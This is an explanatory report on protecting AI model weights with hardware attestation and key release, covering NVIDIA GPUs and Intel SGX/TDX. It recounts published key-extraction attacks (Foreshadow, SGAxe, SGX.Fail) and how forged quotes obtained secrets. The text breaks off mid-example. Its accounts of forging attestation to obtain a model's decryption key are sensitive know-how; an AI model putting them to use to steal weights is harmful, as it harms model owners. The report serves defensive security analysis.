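# Attestation failures, chip-vendor keys and the release of model decryption keys

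## How does a chip qualify for a model's decryption key?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, so a developer takes a risk by putting the weights on a machine it doesn't control, such as a rented cloud computer or a server in a customer's data centre. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features meant to protect the weights there. The developer stores only encrypted weights on the machine and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. A chip receives the key after it produces a signed report, checked by a remote party, showing that it is genuine and has loaded approved software. This process is called attestation, and the signed document is the attestation report. Intel and AMD build the feature into server processors (CPUs). NVIDIA has built it into its graphics processors (GPUs), on which many of the largest models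 run, since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 chip.

An attacker who steals an encrypted model can't read it without also obtaining the decryption key, which is far smaller than the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte. The key for that file is typically 32 bytes long.

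An intruder can still store the copied file and wait until the key service fails or somebody breaks the cipher, a risk the guide calls "harvest now, decrypt later". Re-encrypting the weights with a new key doesn't protect copies already taken unless the owner also destroys the old key.

### The parts of the check

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file, so the machine that runs the model must receive the key. To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits exactly those bytes. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. Certificates form a chain in which the key in each certificate verifies the signature on the one below it. The root certificate at the top is signed with its own key, so the checker must already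 have a copy from a source it trusts. For a chip, this is the vendor root certificate.

Every chip starts from its boot ROM, code that nobody can change after manufacture. In secure boot, the boot ROM runs the next piece of firmware only if it has a valid signature from the vendor, and each piece checks the next in the same way. The vendor creates these signatures with its private firmware-signing key. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) and stores it where later software cannot overwrite it. Secure boot alone allows old firmware with a known vulnerability to run, because that firmware still has a valid signature, so a remote party needs the measurements to detect and reject it.

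All of this assumes that the boot ROM is sound and that nobody has read the secrets in the chip's fuses, which are write-once storage. Engineers call each of these a root of trust, meaning a component or key that every later check assumes is correct.

The weights end up inside a protected boundary, which on a CPU is either an enclave or a confidential VM. An enclave is a region of the processor's execution and memory that the operating system cannot access. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host running it cannot read it.

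### One request, from challenge to key

Suppose a company licenses a model and runs it in its own building. The encrypted weights are on the server's disk, and a service that the model's owner trusts holds the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a blueprint for this situation, divides the trusted service into a key release service, which hands over the key, and a verifier, which checks the attestation reports. A request runs as follows, with one detail in step 2 added from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

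1. The server starts a confidential VM, and software inside it requests the key. The key release service replies with a random number chosen for this request alone. The report must contain that number, so a report recorded last week is useless.
2. The software in the VM collects one report from the CPU (Intel calls its version a quote) and another from the GPU. It also generates a fresh pair of keys and places the public one in the report, under the chip's signature.
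3. The verifier checks the signature on each report, then the certificate for the key that signed it, and so on up to its own copy of the vendor root certificate.
4. The verifier queries the vendor's revocation service about those certificates. Revocation is a declaration that a certificate or a patch level is no longer acceptable. Without it, a key known to have leaked would go on passing step 3.
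5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the published fingerprints of approved firmware and software. NVIDIA publishes them for its own firmware and driver, while the model's owner decides which VM image to approve.
6. If everything matches, the key release service encrypts the model's key to the public key from step 2 and sends it. The host carries the traffic and sees only ciphertext.
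7. The software in the VM opens the message and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The scheme depends on step 6. The key release service cannot inspect the chip, so it relies on a signature over a public key. Anyone who can produce an acceptable signature over a public key they chose therefore receives the model's decryption key without breaking into the protected memory of a real machine.

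NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the handshake as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. The drawback is that a later revocation has no effect on a key that has already been released.

Where the key release service runs matters as much as what it checks. A guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic compares three placements. The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient and often supports attestation already, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any chip. The provider itself could do the same. Running the service on the model owner's own machine prevents this, but the owner must then build it securely and check the attestation reports correctly, which the guide describes as a challenging engineering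 task. The third option is to run the service inside the protected boundary, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret a RAND report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this for its top two security levels, which are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states.

### The H100's certificates and report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the most detailed outside account of NVIDIA's version. The firmware inside the GPU is closed, so the researchers studied the H100 by adding probes to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and intercepting the traffic between software and GPU. Their server paired H100s with AMD processors.

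Each H100 leaves the factory with a device identity key, a private key unique to that chip, burned into its fuses. At boot, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive a second private key, the attestation key, which signs attestation reports. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, not the reports themselves. Different measured firmware should yield a different attestation key, so a stolen attestation key is tied to one chip in one firmware state. A stolen device identity key would be worse, because the thief could certify any attestation key they generated.

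Five certificates connect a report to NVIDIA. The verifier reads the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate from the GPU, and takes the Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates from the driver ("model" here means the model of chip). It then replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a consistent chain that ended at a false root. As it works up the chain, the verifier checks each certificate with NVIDIA's online revocation service.

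The verifier requests the report only after this step. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a measurement specification, a size field and the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The records cover only a sample of the chip's state, because hashing every register and all of memory would be impractical. Another block of data identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses those identifiers to download the matching reference values, which NVIDIA publishes as signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The manifests have their own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root itself. If any record doesn't match its reference value, the GPU fails. If every record matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

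The check that Gu and colleagues traced runs inside the confidential VM and protects the VM's user from a fake GPU. A remote key release service needs to establish for itself that the GPU is genuine. In NVIDIA's blueprint, the verifier can forward the GPU report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA runs alongside its revocation and manifest services. A model owner who runs the verifier instead still depends on NVIDIA for the reference values and for information on which certificates are still valid, as well as for the chip and its signed firmware.

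### What NVIDIA has not published

Much of this account is reconstructed, because NVIDIA's overviews show the GPU's security processors in diagrams without documenting what they do. Gu and colleagues found the patents more detailed but too abstract to interpret precisely. For the boot order, they had to rely on a developer forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, which gives the order as an external security controller on boards that have one, the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, and then a processor called SEC2. The driver's code shows how the early stages load and check signed images, but the hand-over from the GPU System Processor to SEC2 happens inside the chip, where it can't be observed.

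It is not even certain which processor signs the reports. An NVIDIA conference talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2, which they describe as the only engine with access to the device identity key, yet they also tie the Device Identity Certificate to the boot ROM of the GPU System Processor. They argue that the choice between the Foundation Security Processor and SEC2 makes no difference to security, since both lie inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for an attacker who stays outside the GPU, but the choice matters a good deal when working out which boot ROM must be free of faults to keep the key secret.

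The study also measured how much of the GPU a hostile host can still see. The researchers read every field in the chip's 16-megabyte window of control registers, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and public documents do not explain all of them. Commands sent between the CPU and GPU were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not, so a host could follow the calls and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They could not reach a conclusion about the path used by CUDA, the programming layer through which applications use the GPU, because its runtime is closed.

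Some evidence on bulk transfers comes from the next generation of chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) monitored the decryption library while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB to the CPU, and counted 17,505 calls that handled 8.44 GiB in all. The data crossed the link encrypted. They were measuring performance and assumed that the security guarantee holds.

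### One boundary or two

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two designs for accelerators with built-in support for confidential computing, according to where the model's key can be used. In the one-boundary design, the key can be used only inside the accelerator, which either generates it or obtains it from the key release service based on its own attestation report. The CPU passes along data it cannot read and needs no protection.

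In the two-boundary design, the accelerator shares an encrypted channel with the CPU. A program on the CPU must hold the weights unencrypted before encrypting them for that channel, so the program also needs a protected boundary, which a confidential VM provides.

NVIDIA's H100 follows the two-boundary design. Gu and colleagues state that its confidential mode requires a confidential VM, which Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization provides. At start-up, the driver in the VM and the GPU negotiate a shared secret, from which they derive 44 session keys for the channels between them. The VM decrypts the weights with the model's key, which never enters the GPU, then encrypts them again under a session key and leaves them in ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, where they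 stay in plaintext while the model runs.

So the secrecy of the weights depends on two companies' hardware, and a thief can succeed if either fails. The VM holds the weights before the GPU does and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the VM "effectively undermines the integrity of the GPU-CC" (GPU confidential computing). The CPU's report is signed under a separate hierarchy of keys, and Intel and AMD each have their own root. If that report is forged and the "confidential VM" is an ordinary program under the attacker's control, a valid GPU report doesn't protect the weights. The key release service therefore has to check both reports, and it needs some assurance that both come from the same machine.

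### What changed with Blackwell and Rubin

For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, NVIDIA still describes a private signing key fused into the GPU at manufacture, and a verifier that checks GPU and CPU evidence together before the model's key goes to the confidential VM. The changes are mostly in the connections between components. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, explains that Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's interconnect, which was unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Blackwell can also extend the VM's boundary directly to the GPU over an encrypted connection, which removes the shared staging memory, provided that the CPU, firmware and driver support it.

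In the first stable release, which NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* of August 2025 list as generally available, the B200 was limited to one GPU per confidential VM and still used the staging memory. Asad and Grunseid have since run eight B200s under Intel TDX and measured a 1 to 3 per cent loss of throughput for well-configured inference.

Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that, starting with Blackwell, SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor, which the Foundation Security Processor did on Hopper. Conclusions about the boot process of the H100, a Hopper chip, may therefore not fully apply to Blackwell.

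Rubin, the third generation, extends the boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of its own Vera CPUs, but does not specify the certificates or report formats behind it. In this configuration, Vera replaces the Intel or AMD processor, so NVIDIA is responsible for both the CPU and GPU sides. This leaves one fewer vendor to rely on but increases the reliance on NVIDIA.

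A verifier must also accept dozens of separate devices as one system. At a confidential computing conference in June, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that binding components into trusted subsystems remains a challenge. Binding is meant to prevent substitution and relay, which means passing off one machine's genuine report as another's.

NVIDIA has also added an option called Confidential Bare Metal, which does not use the operator's virtual machines. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it launched on 21 October 2026 and lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. NVIDIA says the model's owner operates and verifies the environment while the infrastructure provider stays outside its boundary, although the provider still has the building and the machines.

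### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

As of June 2026, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the attacks a confidential VM should withstand: a host administrator reading the VM's memory, a search for unencrypted weights on disk, attempts to pull keys from ordinary VM secret stores, and the use of standard debugging tools. It does not cover a malicious VM image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the VM, or an application that logs its users' data. It also excludes side channels (secrets inferred from by-products such as timing or power use), physical attack, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key release service, and the operator can always switch the machine off.

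For a model running in somebody else's building, the most important exclusion is physical attack, and NVIDIA's documents differ on which physical attacks are out of scope. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur counts "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out. It says that interposers, devices inserted into a connection to record the data crossing it, will not expose data on the PCIe link between CPU and GPU or on the memory bus. The 2026 threat model excludes physical attacks without making this distinction. Gu and colleagues, describing the same threat model from outside NVIDIA, exclude only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, NVIDIA cannot protect data on the memory bus by itself, because the white paper leaves encryption of the VM's memory to the CPU vendor.

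The threat model likewise includes no guarantee that the countermeasures against side channels are enough. According to the white paper, confidential mode switches off the performance counters and the debugging port, and restricts the server's remote-management controller to basic health data. No property of the chip can protect against the administrator of the key release service, who can release the key to anything.

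Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list theft of the private keys behind attestation as a risk inherent to the technology, however well the developer builds the rest. A verifier cannot inspect the machine, so it infers the machine's state from signatures and hashes. Every check can still pass when any of the following is true of the machine.

| What has gone wrong | What the verifier receives | What the attacker gains |
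|---|---|---|
| Someone has copied the signing key | A valid signature on a report the attacker composed | The model's key, sent to a public key of the attacker's choosing |
| The report comes from another machine | A genuine, current report from a genuine chip | Approval for a machine that could not earn it |
| The attacker has subverted the boot code | Correct-looking measurements, recorded by the subverted code | Control of the chip that decrypts or uses the weights |
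| The firmware is old | A correct vendor signature and a version still on the accepted list | A known flaw to exploit once the key arrives |
| Someone has misused the vendor's authority | Firmware or a device certificate with a valid vendor signature | Code or a fake device that passes as the vendor's own |
| The verifier or its administrator is compromised | Any report at all, since the result no longer depends on it | The model's key, with no attack on a chip |

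## How were attestation keys taken from Intel SGX, and what did they unlock?

An attacker who copies a chip's signing key can forge attestation reports without using the chip again. Researchers have copied such keys several times from Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the enclave feature that Intel introduced with its Skylake processors. All of that work was on CPUs, not AI accelerators. It is relevant to model weights because commercial services released secrets in return for SGX reports, and at least one did so for a forged report.

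### The quoting enclave

When the operating system loads an SGX enclave, the processor computes a hash of the enclave's initial code and data, called its measurement. No software, including the enclave itself, can change the measurement afterwards. The processor also holds a master secret that only its key-derivation hardware can read, and an enclave can request keys that depend on both this secret and the enclave's identity. One of these is the sealing key, which the enclave uses to encrypt data it needs to keep on disk. An unrelated enclave on the same processor gets a different key and can't decrypt the data.

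Some parts of SGX were too complex to build in hardware, so Intel wrote them as enclaves and signed them itself. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes three. The launch enclave controls which other enclaves may start. The provisioning enclave, which normally runs once on each machine, proves to an Intel server that the processor is genuine, obtains the machine's attestation key and seals it to disk. On every request, the quoting enclave unseals that key and signs the measurement of the enclave being attested, producing a quote.

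The recipient of a quote sends it to the Intel Attestation Service, the verifier in this scheme, which checks the signature and returns a status. A good status means that a genuine Intel processor loaded an enclave with the stated measurement. If that measurement matches the recipient's reference value, the recipient sends the enclave the secret.

SGX attestation depends on a private key kept in an encrypted file. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016) describes the file as a backup copy of the key, encrypted under a sealing key that the hardware provides. The quoting enclave signs only measurements that come from the processor, but the signature doesn't show where a measurement came from. Anyone with the key can therefore sign the hash of any enclave, including one that isn't running.

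### The EPID group signature

Intel chose a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) for signing quotes so that verifiers could not identify the machine and track its user from one service to the next. Each processor in a group has its own private key, but signatures from all of them verify against a single public key, so the verifier learns only that some member of the group signed.

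Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, in *CacheQuote* (2018), set out the mathematics. The core of a processor's private key is a secret random number $f$. The rest is a credential, which amounts to Intel's signature on $f$. To sign a message, the quoting enclave picks a fresh random value $B$ and computes

$$K = B^f$$

in a mathematical setting where nobody knows a practical way to work back from $B$ and $K$ to $f$. It publishes $B$ and $K$ with a zero-knowledge proof, meaning a proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. The statement is that the signer knows the $f$ behind $K$ and holds Intel's credential for that same $f$. Since $B$ changes every time, two signatures from one processor look as unrelated as signatures from two different processors.

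Revocation relies on the same equation. If Intel obtains a leaked $f$, it adds it to a list, and the verifier computes $B^f$ for each entry and rejects the signature if the result equals $K$. If Intel has only a suspicious signature, it can list that signature's $B$ and $K$ instead, and every signer must then prove that its own $f$ did not produce the pair. Both methods require someone to notice the theft. Until revocation, a verifier can't tell an attacker with an extracted key from a real device, according to the explainer *Enhanced Privacy ID*. Intel has no reason to list anything if the thief keeps the key private and signs only plausible quotes.

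CacheQuote recovered only part of the attestation key, and the damage was to privacy. The quoting enclave's arithmetic took fewer steps when a one-time random number was short, and the researchers counted the steps by watching the processor's cache. About 10,600 signatures from a Skylake laptop were enough to compute $f$. They could not forge quotes without the credential, but they could test $K = B^f$ on any signature and so recognise every quote that the laptop had signed or would sign. The quoting enclave encrypts its signatures to the attestation provider, so only that provider could exploit the leak. The researchers took the provider's role by substituting their own encryption key. Intel was the only provider they knew of, and EPID was used mainly to hide the machine from the provider.

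### How Foreshadow read a sealed-off memory

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) obtained the whole attestation key in *Foreshadow*. Two groups found the flaw independently. A group at KU Leuven reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a group from Technion, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and Australia's Data61 reported it on 23 January. They published together that August.

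The attack depends on speculative execution, a technique that makes processors faster. A processor may run the next instructions before a permission check finishes, using a provisional value, and discard their results if the check fails. Any memory those instructions touched is still in the cache, a small, fast store next to the processor's core. An attacker can arrange for the instructions to touch a different location for each possible value of a secret byte, then time a read from each location. The fastest read shows which location is in the cache, and therefore what the byte was.

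Meltdown, an attack that became public in January 2018, read the operating system's memory in this way but did not work on SGX. When outside software reads enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value without raising an error, so the provisional instructions received only that value. Some commentators mistakenly concluded that SGX was immune. Conference slides by Van Bulck and colleagues quoted a February 2018 *International Business Times* article that described enclaves as "completely secure".

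Foreshadow avoided the dummy value by making the read fail earlier. Before reading memory, the processor translates the program's address into a physical location, using tables that the operating system controls, and then runs the SGX check. If the tables mark a page as absent, translation stops and the SGX check never happens. The processor has meanwhile begun searching its first-level cache for the physical location, and it passes any data it finds there to the provisional instructions. The program never officially receives the value, but an attacker can recover it from the trace those instructions leave in the cache. Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) reconstructed this sequence in *Foreshadow-NG* and suspected that Intel runs the translation and the cache search in parallel for speed.

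SGX encrypts enclave data only when it leaves the processor package, so the data is plaintext in the first-level cache. The attack worked only if the secret was in that cache at the right moment. An attacker who controlled the operating system could ensure this by moving an enclave page out of protected memory and back in, which left a plaintext copy in the cache. The victim enclave did not have to contain a bug or even run. A basic version of the attack worked from an ordinary program without administrator rights.

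The leak was in the processor, so better-written enclaves would not have helped. *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* (Swami, 2017) had analysed Intel's provisioning and quoting enclaves a year before Foreshadow and reported largely positive findings. The Foreshadow team also credited Intel's enclaves with erasing sensitive data as soon as possible.

### From a sealing key to forged reports

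The researchers then extracted the sealing key of Intel's quoting enclave and used it to decrypt the file on disk that held the machine's attestation key. They also extracted the secrets of Intel's launch enclave.

The researchers tested the stolen keys by starting rogue production enclaves, which Intel's launch control should have stopped. They also forged local attestation, in which one enclave proves its identity to another on the same processor. For remote attestation, they signed quotes for code that was running outside SGX, entirely under their control, and the Intel Attestation Service approved the quotes. This was about the strongest confirmation possible, since every SGX customer relied on that service to verify quotes.

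Foreshadow can read enclave memory but cannot change it. It still defeated the guarantee that a remote enclave is running unmodified code, because SGX proves integrity with a signature, and that proof depends on the signing key staying secret. Sealed storage failed for the same reason. An attacker with the sealing key can open a file, alter it and seal it again, and the enclave that owns the file cannot detect the change.

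The 2018 abstract states that the extracted keys "affect millions of devices". The effect extended beyond the processors whose keys were taken because the researchers' forged quotes passed the same anonymous check as genuine ones, and recipients could not tell which processor's key had signed a quote. Until Intel revoked it, a single leaked key could sign quotes for any number of fake machines, which made quotes from honest machines weaker evidence too. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all SGX-capable Core processors, in the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not Atom processors with SGX. On the project's website, also called *Foreshadow*, the researchers add that victims are unlikely to detect the attack because it leaves no traces in typical log files.

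An attacker with the attestation key can also intercept the connection between a service and a real enclave, present a forged quote and read everything sent afterwards. Van Bulck and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to send a private cryptocurrency key to an SGX-based wallet but sends it to a thief instead.

The team's two papers differ in how much they emphasize flaws in SGX's design. Anjuna, a company that sells tools for SGX, quotes a passage from the 2018 paper in which the researchers call Foreshadow an implementation bug that does not undermine the architecture. In the 2019 article, Van Bulck and colleagues write of "the brittleness of the current SGX design". The two statements are compatible. The bug was in one chipmaker's handling of a cache lookup, which new silicon could fix. The design determined how far the damage spread, by giving each machine a long-lived signing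 key that software handled and by making every signature anonymous. The researchers' conference slides advise designers of such systems to avoid a single point of failure.

### Intel's repair and what it left open

A software patch alone could not protect SGX, because SGX is designed to withstand a hostile operating system and so can't rely on it to apply a fix. Intel therefore issued new microcode, low-level code that changes how an existing processor behaves. The update makes the processor flush its first-level cache whenever execution leaves an enclave and after the page-moving operations that the researchers had exploited.

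While an enclave is running, however, its data is still in the cache. Intel's HyperThreading makes one physical core behave as two logical cores that share the first-level cache. The researchers had already shown an attack from the neighbouring logical core. When Weisse and colleagues wrote their report, they had not yet reproduced that attack on patched machines and could not say whether it still worked.

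A quote now records whether HyperThreading is on, and Intel leaves the recipient to decide whether to accept the risk of trusting a machine that has it on. The processor also derives different keys for the two settings, so an enclave can't open data with HyperThreading on if it sealed the data with HyperThreading off. Weisse and colleagues doubted that this would work for businesses that send secrets to consumers' devices, because few customers would go into their BIOS settings to disable a feature that Intel had advertised as improving performance by up to 30 per cent.

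A microcode update stops further leaks through the same flaw but does nothing about keys already copied. Intel deals with those through trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is the hardware, firmware and software on which SGX's security depends. In a recovery, patched machines get new attestation keys, and Intel's service stops fully approving machines still on the old security version. Recovery has little effect if the recipient of a quote accepts old machines anyway.

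### SGAxe: the keys come out again

In June 2020, nearly two years after the Foreshadow patches, another research team published SGAxe, which again took attestation keys from SGX. It built on CacheOut, a flaw disclosed that January, which leaks data as the first-level cache evicts it. According to The Hacker News (2020), Intel had already sent computer makers a microcode fix for CacheOut, which reached users through BIOS updates. Intel responded to SGAxe by promising a TCB recovery that would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys.

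At the time, Intel's service still trusted the stolen key. The researchers demonstrated this with a Twitter account that would attest to anything people tweeted at it, and the account signed more than 100 quotes within two hours. They put a fixed developer identity in the quotes so that nobody could use one to impersonate a real product. The service kept trusting the key for a month after the paper came out. Intel couldn't withdraw trust quickly because honest users needed time to install the BIOS update and would otherwise have failed attestation too.

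The SGAxe team concluded that SGX-based copy protection was effectively useless, because an attacker could trivially recover any secret a service sent to an enclave. Another group later tested this conclusion on a commercial product.

### The film player that accepted a fake enclave

Blu-ray discs carry encrypted films, and a licensing body called AACS LA controls the keys through a system called AACS. Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a 2023 conference talk, recounts how people extracted keys for the first version of AACS from a software player. AACS LA revoked those keys, but others kept finding new ones in places such as software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware. For 4K Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, AACS LA introduced a second version, AACS2, and kept the specification secret. Playing these discs on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD player and an Intel processor with SGX.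 The decryption ran inside an enclave so that the PC's owner could watch the film but not reach the keys.

PowerDVD's enclave received the AACS2 keys from an online service after proving through attestation that it was a genuine CyberLink enclave on a genuine Intel processor.

CyberLink accepted machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, which Intel's attestation service gives to machines that lack current security fixes. A strict service would refuse them, but CyberLink accepted them because people who buy films don't keep their BIOS up to date. SGX had already limited playback to a small share of PCs, and requiring BIOS updates would have reduced that share further. The pool of eligible machines was also ageing, because Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors from the 11th generation onwards, and newer machines cannot play the discs.

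The SGX.Fail researchers took advantage of this policy in *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. They installed PowerDVD on a computer with a Core i7-6820HQ, a Skylake processor without the Foreshadow patches, and it played the discs. They then used Foreshadow to extract the machine's attestation keys, which let them sign their own reports.

With the attestation keys, the team ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX, as ordinary software, and could reverse engineer it completely. Most importantly, they ran the code that requests the AACS2 keys. It contacted the service and presented a report that the team had signed themselves. The service could not distinguish their version from a real enclave and sent the keys. The researchers write that anyone with the AACS2 keys could play Ultra HD Blu-rays without SGX. They also documented the AACS2 algorithm, which AACS LA had tried to keep secret.

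Intel's hardware had leaked the signing key, and CyberLink still accepted reports from machines in a state that Intel had flagged, so the attack did not require breaking the discs' encryption or finding a fault in CyberLink's cryptography. The researchers treat CyberLink's policy as a dilemma more than as carelessness, since the alternative was a player that worked on only a few trusted machines. They informed CyberLink before publishing and expected PowerDVD to keep trusting unpatched machines.

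### From film keys to model keys

A model key release service makes the same kind of decision as the AACS2 service. The researchers tested a film player, so the right-hand column below is inferred from their result.

| Role | PowerDVD | Model key release (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted content that the attacker already has | A disc from a shop | A copy of the encrypted weights |
| Secret worth stealing | AACS2 keys | The model's decryption key |
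| Approved software | CyberLink's enclave | The confidential VM image, with the GPU's firmware and driver |
| Party that hands over the secret | The AACS2 key service | The key release service |
| Evidence it relies on | A quote signed with an EPID key | Reports signed with the CPU's and the GPU's attestation keys |
| Policy on old machines | Accepts GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The minimum security version that the model's owner sets |
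| What a copied signing key allows | Running the enclave's code as ordinary software and collecting the keys | Presenting an ordinary program as a confidential VM and collecting the model's key |

The closest parallel is in who holds the machine. The owner of a PC with PowerDVD was both the customer and the potential attacker, with full control of the operating system and unlimited time. A company that runs a licensed model in its own building is in the same position. In the cloud, the provider's administrators are in that position, not the tenant.

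The comparison between CyberLink and a model's owner is weakest on the policy towards old machines. CyberLink had to serve strangers with whatever computers they happened to own. A model's owner deals with a modest number of servers under contract, and can require the current security version, rule out HyperThreading and refuse any machine it hasn't enrolled by name. Under those rules, the unpatched Skylake machine would have failed the status check. A server that falls behind on a BIOS update would also lose access to the model until somebody patches it, but a data centre can plan for this and a household can't.

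The model's owner can also identify the chip requesting a key. EPID was designed to hide which chip signed an attestation, whereas the certificate chain of NVIDIA's H100 identifies the individual GPU. An owner could therefore release keys only to GPUs on its own list, and would have reason for suspicion if the same GPU seemed to be in two places. After a confirmed theft of an attestation key, NVIDIA could revoke only the affected chip.

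Requiring both a CPU report and a GPU report gives less protection than it appears to. A thief with a copied CPU key would still need an acceptable GPU report, but someone who operates the server may well have a genuine GPU in it that could produce one. A fake VM would also receive the weights before the GPU does.

A model's owner has more to lose from one mistake. After the early AACS leaks, the licensing body could revoke the exposed keys and protect later discs with new ones. A model developer may have most of its investment in a single set of weights, which it can't replace in the same way.

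A strict policy also works only if the status it relies on is accurate. The key extracted in SGAxe still passed attestation for a month after publication. The SGX.Fail researchers took a master key from the Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX, while Intel's service still trusted processors with a publicly known flaw. Complete patching may not be enough either. CyberInsider reports that TEE.fail, which attacks the connection between processor and memory, extracted signing keys from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate".

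## Can attestation keys be taken from fully patched servers?

Foreshadow and SGAxe exploited flaws that Intel could patch, so a service that refused unpatched machines had some protection. In 2025 two research teams extracted secrets from Intel servers by placing a device between the processor and its memory modules. They exploited the way the processor encrypts memory, which Intel can't change with an update. One team obtained the key that Intel's server attestation relies on, from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date. The experiments were all on CPUs, but NVIDIA's H100 receives a model's weights from a confidential VM on a CPU of this kind.

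### The provisioning certification key

Intel's newer attestation scheme for servers replaces EPID's anonymous group signature with ordinary signatures and a certificate for each machine. Anyone with the certificates can check a quote without sending it to Intel.

The quoting enclave still signs the quotes, and a second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave (PCE), certifies the quoting enclave's key. Intel (2023) describes the set-up for TDX:

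1. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key on the machine and keeps the private half to itself.
2. The processor produces a local report containing a hash of the public half, with an authentication code that only the PCE on the same machine can check.
3. The PCE checks the code, then derives its own private key from secrets in the processor. This is the provisioning certification key (PCK), and no other enclave can derive it.
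4. The PCE signs the local report with the PCK, which certifies the attestation key.
5. Intel publishes a certificate for the PCK, with a chain that leads up to Intel's root.

The PCK has the same role as the device identity key in an H100, and its theft has the same consequence.

The PCK comes from a secret called the Provisioning Root Key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021, explains that in a machine with one processor, the processor holds this secret in its fuses. Intel keeps a copy, from which it computes the same PCK, and issues the certificate. In a server with several processors, the processors generate shared keys at random on first boot and send them, encrypted, to an Intel registration service, which derives the PCK from them. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*,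 a guide for data-centre operators, requires Xeon Scalable servers to register in this way even if they have only one processor.

The PCK also depends on the machine's patch level, so an update gives the machine a new one. An attacker who breaks into an unpatched machine gets a PCK whose certificate lists the old patch level, and a strict verifier rejects it. This defends well against Foreshadow-style theft, but it assumes attackers can't extract keys from a patched machine.

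TDX's quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a server must have SGX enabled to attest a confidential VM. The processor gives the quoting enclave a report on the VM, and the enclave signs it with a key that the PCE has certified. Anyone who obtains the PCK can therefore forge evidence for both SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines.

### Memory encryption without a counter

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it over the bus to its memory modules. Someone with a device on the bus can see the ciphertext and when it passes.

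Intel's first SGX processors, made for PCs, encrypted memory using a counter that changed with every write, so writing the same data twice produced two unrelated ciphertexts. A tree of integrity codes let the processor detect memory that had been altered or replaced with an older copy. The tree took up memory, and each access to protected memory required extra reads to check its integrity. Johnson and colleagues, who wanted enclaves large enough to hold whole applications, write that adding one level to the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight but increased memory traffic.

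Intel removed the tree and switched to a standard cipher mode called AES-XTS. According to Intel, a two-processor server could then protect up to 1 TB of enclave memory. The limit had been 512 MB on the PC version, by the figures of the TEE.fail researchers. In simplified form, AES-XTS encrypts a 16-byte block $P$ at physical address $a$ as

$$C = E_{K_1}(P \oplus T) \oplus T, \qquad T = E_{K_2}(a)$$

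where $E$ is the AES cipher, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are secret keys and $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. The mask $T$ depends only on the address and the key. The same data at two addresses gives different ciphertexts, but the same data at the same address always gives the same one until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

The toy example below uses invented one-byte ciphertexts. A program writes "yes" or "no" to a single address five times.

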